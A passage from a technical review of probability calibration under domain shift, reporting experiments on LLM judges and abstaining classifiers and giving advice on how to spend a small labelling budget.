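In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026), Afrin and Shihab tested most of these corrections on language models acting as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and scored that model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. The domains were the same eight tasks as before, with 40 answers in each.

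Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave the 448 primary transfers described earlier. Four larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the primary transfers with answers from a different model added 448, for a total of 1,176 transfers with 13 judges.

For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted the correction on 24 source answers and tested it on 24 target answers. The other 16 target answers were available as a small labelled sample. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These are the results for the primary transfers.

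| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Label-shift correction by EM | 0.437 | 49% |
| Platt scaling, source labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted source labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, source labels | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
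| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling on 16 target labels did best, but a probability of 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. The judges' original probabilities were so overconfident that most of the improvement could have come from moving them towards 50%, as temperature scaling does. This also helps explain why it rarely did harm. Platt scaling also has an intercept, so it can carry the source domain's share of correct answers into a target domain with a different share. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same probability.

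Platt scaling on source labels did worse with stronger judges. It raised the average Brier score of the four larger judges by 0.018 and made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a much better score of 0.232, and the same method raised it by 0.052. Its probabilities had less room for improvement, so a correction fitted to another domain was more likely to hurt. With 16 target labels, Platt scaling lowered the judge's score by 0.052 and harmed no transfer. Both Claude results come from a single judge.

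**Why weighting made no difference.** The estimated weights were nearly equal, giving an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, so weighted Platt scaling was practically the same as ordinary Platt scaling. Afrin and Shihab also built an artificial covariate shift in which weighting should matter. There it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The domain classifier separated source and target questions almost perfectly, and Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains didn't overlap in the features they used, words and word pairs from the questions. Features such as answer length or the type of mistake might have shown more overlap.

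The label-shift correction worked in an artificial test with pure label shift, lowering the score from 0.233 to 0.214. Using the true prevalence lowered it to 0.173. The correction's failure on real transfers suggests that the domains differed in more than their share of correct answers. But EM had only 16 unlabelled scores from each target, so noisy estimates may have caused some of the harm.

Platt scaling fitted on the other domains improved the probabilities but led to worse decisions in a separate test. The system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. Scaling raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed many probabilities below 0.5, which reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%.

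The Brier score can improve while this happens. Suppose a map lowers a wrong answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and a right answer's from 0.55 to 0.45. The wrong answer's squared error falls by 0.60 and the right answer's rises by 0.10, so the average error falls. But the system still accepts the wrong answer and now rejects the right one. The answers are still in the same order, so lowering the threshold to 0.45 would restore the old decisions. An operator who changes the probabilities should check the threshold again.

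Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so its result is noisy, and the 448 transfers reuse the same eight judges and 320 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of transfers that got worse was 0% to 24% for temperature scaling on target labels and 2% to 26% for temperature scaling on source labels, so the difference between 9% and 13% could easily be chance. The broader pattern is more secure, because temperature scaling on target labels was the best method or tied for best in all ten ways of splitting the answers. With answers from the second model, it made 5% of transfers worse, compared with 24% for Platt scaling on source labels and 59% for the label-shift correction.

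### Reweighting a system that can abstain

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its score is high enough. Its precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. One test used a classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of its categories.

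When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the old thresholds gave a precision of 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data by the true change in prevalence corrected the label shift and raised precision to 93.5%, above the study's default target of 90%, but coverage was 45.5%, so the system turned away more than half of its traffic. With estimated weights, coverage was 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

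They then kept the requests the same and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. This changes the labels given the inputs, so weights based on the inputs can't help, because Q(x)/P(x) is 1 for every request. At 5% severity, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, the system could no longer show that any threshold met the target, so it stopped answering.

Detecting such a change also takes many labels. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

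### Spending a small label budget

An operator with labels from several other domains can fit one temperature to all of them before labelling anything in the target. In the judge experiments, this did almost as well on average as using 16 target labels, though it made more transfers worse.

The operator should use the first target labels to fit one number. Temperature is a sensible choice if the model is known to be overconfident. If an offset or a new prevalence is more likely, as in B and C, the operator should keep the slope at 1 and fit the intercept. This corrects either problem, so the operator doesn't need to know which one applies.

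Sixteen labels may be too few when positives are rare. A random sample of 16 inputs from B has a 19% chance of containing no positives, and the fitted intercept would then give every input a probability near zero. With 100 random labels, the estimated chance of a positive at 1.645 would usually fall between 2% and 12%. The true chance is 5%, and A's curve gives 29%.

The operator can fit the correction with fewer labels by using the scores to choose which inputs to label. This doesn't bias the fit, because the share of positives at a given score doesn't depend on how many inputs with that score the operator picks. It would bias an estimate of prevalence, which needs a random sample or weights. Inputs with about a 50% chance of being positive are the most informative for fitting the intercept. In B, a label on one of these gives as much information about the intercept as nearly five random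 labels.

The operator doesn't know where those inputs are, but can look for them in two rounds of labelling. A's curve reaches 50% at a score of 2.10, so the operator could first label inputs from B around that score. Only about 12% of these would turn out to be positive, so the operator could label inputs with higher scores in the second round.

When a system has only one threshold, Flores and colleagues point out that good decisions require the probabilities to be accurate only at that threshold. Elsewhere, they just need to fall on the correct side of it. The operator can then concentrate the labels around the score where the decision should change.

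With a few hundred labels, an operator can reasonably fit the slope too and hold some labels back for testing. Isotonic regression needs even more labels because it estimates many separate levels instead of one or two numbers. An operator should also check the AUC before using more labels for calibration, because calibration can't restore a lost ranking like D's.

Proving that a system meets a target takes far more labels than improving it. Afrin and Shihab would have needed at least 1,266 labels per domain to estimate the averages behind their calibration test to within 5 percentage points, so they recommend using a small set of labels for fitting instead. Priye and colleagues calculate that if 95% of a system's answers are right, an 80% chance of certifying a precision of at least 90% requires 179 labelled answers. Certifying fifty groups separately requires 450 labelled answers per group,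 or 13,407 per group if only 91% of the answers are right.
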